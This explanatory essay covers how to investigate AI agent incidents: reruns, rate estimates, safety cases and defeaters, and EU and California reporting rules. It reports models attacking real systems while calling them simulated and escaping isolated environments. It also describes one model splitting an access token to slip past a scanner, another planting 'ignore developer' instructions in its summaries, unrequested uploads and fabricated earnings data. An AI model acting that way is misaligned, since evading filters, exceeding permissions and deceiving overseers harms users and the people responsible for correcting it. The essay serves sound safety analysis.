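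To establish why an agent took an action, investigators need a comparison, such as a replay that shows where a listing came from, or continuations from a transcript with one element changed. They can estimate the failure rate only by counting failures over a known exposure.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What a clean rerun adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the backups? | Server logs, the state of the disk, a complete transcript | Almost nothing, if these records are good |
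| Why did it delete them? | A replay, or continuations from edited transcripts | A little, if the engineers know what differed from the original run |
| How often does it delete them? | Failures counted over a known exposure | An upper bound under the conditions of the rerun |

If the records are poor, reruns in which the agent behaves correctly can cast doubt on whether it misbehaved in the first place. Suppose the company has only a customer's complaint, and the engineers think it equally likely that the agent deleted the folder or that the customer did so by mistake. If they would expect an agent that had deleted the folder to do it again in 10% of reruns, 20 reruns without a deletion lower the probability that the agent was responsible from 50% to 11%. If they would expect a repeat in only one rerun in 1,000, the same 20 reruns lower it to 49.5%. In both cases, a log entry showing the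 delete command under the agent's account would settle the question.

### The dispute over anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" relies too much on striking single cases. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers all worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

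"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers wrote down such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Funding for the field then collapsed.

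A well-known AI example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and falsely told the worker it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check what hints the model received.

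Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a suitable baseline and instead compare a model with perfect behavior, although any system with some randomness will sometimes behave imperfectly without bad intent. In one study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad moves.

The usual reply is that one verified case proves a behavior is possible. In one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticize, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The paper draws no conclusion about how likely such behavior is and treats its example "as an existence proof". Summerfield and colleagues welcome such caveats, but point out that later papers and news stories can drop them. They recommend accompanying any example with how often the behavior occurred and under what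 circumstances. The institute did so for its own hacking challenge in 2026, reporting both the number of harmful runs and the worst case.

For the deleted backups, the strength of each argument depends on the claim:

- **Selection.** The deletion attracted attention because it was striking. That biases an estimate of the rate, but an event picked out of 10,000 runs still happened.
- **Missing details.** "AI agent deletes customer's backups" is true. If the harness had given the agent a listing that was six minutes out of date, though, the headline would mislead readers about the model, much as the TaskRabbit story does.
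- **No baseline.** Before the company had an agent, an engineer may have deleted the wrong folder just as often. That matters for deciding whether to keep the agent, but it doesn't make the deletion any less real.
- **Interpretation.** Washoe really did make the two signs. One sighting could not show whether she had combined them into a phrase or had named the water and then the bird. A deletion is likewise a fact about files, while "the agent disregards its instructions" describes a tendency.

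A single case proves only that the behavior somebody has verified is possible. The missing files prove that the agent can delete backups, and no control group is needed to show this. But even a hundred missing folders wouldn't prove that the agent schemes if out-of-date listings led to every deletion.

An incident in ordinary work has one advantage over a staged example. Summerfield and colleagues criticize researchers for often building scenarios that push a model toward bad behavior, such as a test in which blackmail was the model's only remaining way to reach its goal. Nobody designed the nightly cleanup to make the agent lose data, so the company can't dismiss the deletion as a product of how a test was set up.

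### What one counterexample does to a claim

How much a verified deletion damages a safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. A single deletion makes "the agent never deletes backups" false, whatever the rate. Few companies write "never", but "the agent does not delete customer data" implies it.

The claim that the agent deletes backups in less than one run in a million can survive a deletion, though with less support. Suppose the company compares two rates, one in a million (the limit of the claim) and one in 10,000, after seeing one deletion in 10,000 runs:

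chance of exactly one deletion at 1 in a million: 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999^9,999 ≈ 0.0099

chance of exactly one deletion at 1 in 10,000: 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^9,999 ≈ 0.37

The deletion is about 37 times as likely at the higher rate, so the odds in favor of the claim fall by the same factor.

| Confidence in the claim before the deletion | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 19% |
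| 99% | 73% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

A company that was 99.9% sure can remain fairly confident, but it should ask why it was so sure. If the reason was millions of earlier clean runs, the calculation should include those runs in the exposure. If the reason was an argument about the agent's design, the deletion is a reason to check that argument again.

A large enough number of runs can reverse the effect. If the one deletion had occurred in two million runs, it would be strong evidence for a rate of one in a million over one in 10,000, because the higher rate would have produced about 200 deletions. A single deletion in about 46,500 runs would be equally likely under either rate, although a rate in between would fit better than both.

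When an incident seems to refute a claim of the form "the agent cannot do this because of safeguard X", investigators need to check whether X was in place. Anthropic's hacking exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but the connection was open. The incidents therefore refuted the claim that the exercises were isolated, but did not show whether isolation would have contained the models. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, which refuted the claim that the isolation could contain them.

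A safeguard can also work as designed without supporting the claim. In one case OpenAI reports, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner had no whole token to detect. The scanner could still block complete tokens, but the claim that it kept the model from using one was false. Similarly, giving the disk-cleaning agent a tool that can't delete protected folders doesn't prevent the agent from overwriting their contents.

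A single incident that the tests missed disproves the claim "our tests would have caught it." Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5's. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

Other misses happen because the behavior is too rare to show up reliably in the number of runs tested. If the agent deletes backups in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the behavior about 90% of the time, even if it reproduces every relevant condition. Such a miss would not contradict a claim that the test would detect any rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence, because the actual rate is below 0.3%. The company would have been wrong only if it had promised that the test would detect everything.

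A claim that a safeguard would have stopped an incident also needs testing if the safeguard was switched off at the time. In July, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents. The September assessment checked this and found that Claude Fable 5's anti-hacking filters would have blocked all three, while the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

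### Defeaters in a safety case

Developers often combine their separate claims in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an organized, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a context. An incident outside that context doesn't directly contradict the case. Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so a safety case for ordinary customers could survive, but it would have to show that those safeguards prevent such attacks.

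A reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a defeater. Suppose the case for the disk-cleaning agent says that it loses customer data in less than one run in a million, partly because it completed 20,000 test runs without a loss. Defeaters can attack this argument in three places:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a rate of loss well above one in a million in the company's own logs.
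- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the grader may have overlooked losses from overwriting, so the 20,000 runs might not all have been clean.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the conclusion. The runs may have been clean, but on the servers of one customer whose disks never switch over.

An incident is especially hard to deal with when its cause is unknown, because nobody can tell which part of the safety argument is wrong. Suppose the company reached one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of three layers of protection. The agent picks the wrong folder in one in 100 runs, the delete tool fails to stop it in one in 100 of those cases, and the spare copy is unusable in one in 100 of the cases that remain. If those rates were right, the chance of a loss within the first 10,000 runs was only 1%. One layer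 may be much weaker than the company thought, or the layers may tend to fail together. Until the engineers know which, they have to treat all three rates and the assumption of independence as doubtful.

Anthropic found an example of layers failing together when it tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught two of the three incidents tested. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the same reasoning that helped the model to carry on also led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

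OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyze rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, so an incident is part of the evidence about whether training may continue.

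In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

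The company relies on four layers: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. On September 20, isolation failed when an agent working on a search task during training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. This refuted the claim that the training environment was cut off from the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, which supports the claim that monitoring can catch a failure of isolation. But the work did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

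OpenAI now stops such a job automatically when it detects a connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A claim about how quickly the company can end an incident also has to include the time it takes to notice the problem and, where a person decides, to give the order.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. This is one way to answer a defeater: find the fault, repair it and collect new evidence. Another is to narrow the claim, for example by excluding servers that switch disks. If neither is possible, the safety case should list the incident as unexplained and state lower confidence in its conclusion.

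New evidence is hard to collect when the failure won't repeat. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI tested new safeguards in a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It warns in a footnote that the model may not misbehave in the same way each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 50 such runs and the safeguards catch nine, their success rate is 90%. Reporting that 49 of 50 runs ended safely would overstate their success rate, because the 40 runs in which the model behaved well didn't test whether the safeguards could catch misbehavior.

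### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models regularly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real systems because of a false but arguably reasonable belief. It published this explanation a week after beginning its review.

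By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation of the models' behavior, but its account of the events was largely the same. It still believes the incidents would not have happened on a closed network. It now also attributes them to two forms of misalignment: the biased reasoning whose source it looked for in its training data, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

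The July explanation holds only if the models believed what they wrote and attacked because they believed it. Later experiments raised doubts about both conditions for Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested whether the model had interpreted the evidence soundly by showing the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

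The two percentages are hard to compare directly because the copies had a direct question to answer, while the model in the incident was busy with a task. It had also read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. These differences could explain part of the gap, but they explain less of the model's failure to reconsider over nearly 1,900 actions. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even though it was searching for cryptocurrency and disposable email accounts, which are unlikely parts of a hacking exercise.

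The model's answers to questions were also inconsistent. When it conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% at most when the researchers asked why it was going ahead, although nothing else had changed.

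The evidence against the second step comes mainly from the edited transcripts, in which the model became much more likely to acknowledge that the internet might be real but went ahead about as often as before. In five places in the original run, its reasoning also contained a remark that the next action would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of these actions was itself harmful, so the remarks are only weak evidence of indifference to harm.

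The evidence does not establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that read its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements might be more confident than its internal state. The model also abandoned its original route to the upload when one line in a tool result explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet.

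The explanation that the models mistook the internet for a simulation never fitted Claude Opus 4.7. Even the July report noted that the model had recognized the company as real in all four runs. It wrongly assumed that a real company could be part of the exercise. A single explanation for all three incidents was therefore likely to be wrong for at least one.

In the July report, only the newest of the three models had stopped on recognizing a real target. Anthropic described this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because the newest model usually continued the attack when researchers resampled the same moment. A single reassuring run, like a single alarming one, is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

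"Operational failure" and "misalignment" can both be correct. The attacks on real systems required an open connection and a model that chose to use it, so removing either would have prevented them. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, similarly blamed that company's incidents on a combination of inadequate security controls and models that had advanced faster than OpenAI expected. The article also reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Even if they are right, that is little evidence of how the model would behave where the controls are missing.

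Anthropic's explanation may change again. METR is investigating the incidents independently, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### What a report of one event should contain

A useful report gives readers enough to judge each claim separately. The table shows what the company might write if its engineers could not reproduce the deletion.

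| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | At 02:07 the agent issued a command that deleted a folder with 3,412 customer files. The server's log confirms it. |
| Evidence kept | Every context, model output and tool result. No copy of the disk from before the run. |
| Exposure | 10,000 nightly runs for 50 customers, all with the same version of the agent. |
| Search method | A script flagged every command that removes, moves or overwrites files, and people read all flagged runs. The search found 17 of 20 planted cases. |
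| Reruns attempted | 300 on a rebuilt disk, none with a deletion. The other programs on the server were not running. |
| Alternative explanations | An out-of-date listing, a rare choice by the model, or a server fault. The records do not rule out any of them. |
| Confidence | Near certain that the agent deleted the folder, low in any one cause. One failure in 10,000 runs gives only a wide range for the rate. |

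The item on reruns should describe the conditions as well as the number. The other programs were not running during the 300 clean reruns, so those reruns could not have produced an out-of-date listing. A reader who isn't told this might take them as evidence that the listing in the original incident was not out of date. The item on alternative explanations is useful to later investigators, who may have records that the first team lacked.

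A report should state its confidence in each claim separately. In July, Anthropic had excellent evidence that its models had entered real systems and much weaker evidence about why. If its report had stated high confidence in the events and low confidence in the cause, it would have needed less revision in September. The September assessment is more careful. It describes the limitations of each method and expresses more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in individual rates.

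OpenAI's six disclosures from September 2026 show how much the evidence can vary. In one, an unreleased model had inserted instructions into its own context summaries, including some to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, so the behavior happened more than once, but calculating a rate would also require the number of summaries searched. In another, on two occasions three months apart, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user. A third covered a single chain of events. A model looked for leaked access keys on GitHub, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up earnings data when it could not retrieve the real figures.

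Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI assigns it to one of three tracks. Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases that involve other organizations, take longer. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and that the framework favors disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain.

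These tracks sort cases by how much work remains. METR instead tries to grade the incidents on its list by severity, which is more useful to readers deciding what to worry about. The two methods can rank cases in opposite orders, since a harmless oddity may be ready in six days while a break-in at another company takes months. Severity is also hard to grade from a short account. For example, the severity of the deleted backups would depend on whether the customer had another copy, which a first notice might not include.

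An early notice works well for an unrepeated event if it reports what happened and leaves the cause open. The main danger is that people will come to accept a provisional explanation as the established one. Anyone who read only Anthropic's July report would still think its newest model could be relied on to stop.

### What the law requires before the cause is known

A provider may be legally required to report an incident well before it can explain it. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The code's deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property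 or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

Anthropic published its revised explanation 47 days after it found the first three incidents. An investigation that took this long could not have established a cause before a five-day or 15-day deadline. The first report of a hard-to-reproduce failure will therefore usually have to describe the event and state that the cause is unknown.

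California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives large AI developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, but it does not have to include an established cause.

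The cause can still affect whether an event qualifies. One of California's categories covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To apply that definition, a developer must decide whether the model was deceptive or merely mistaken, and the investigation may not have settled that. The other categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model.

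Both sets of rules apply to developers of the most capable models, so they would not directly cover a company that uses such a model to clean its disks. Even for those developers, coverage of internally used models can be limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company addresses the European and Californian rules, applies risk assessments to released models. It includes internally used models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

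Strange behavior without measurable harm often falls outside these duties. The Next Web notes that thousands of agent posts on an abandoned wiki do not clearly fit any of the European categories. Such cases may be the most informative for safety research, because they can reveal a tendency before it does damage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's policy since November has been to investigate every breach of its safeguards, harmful or not, and to disclose a breach if possible and appropriate. If employees disagree about whether to publish a case, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides.
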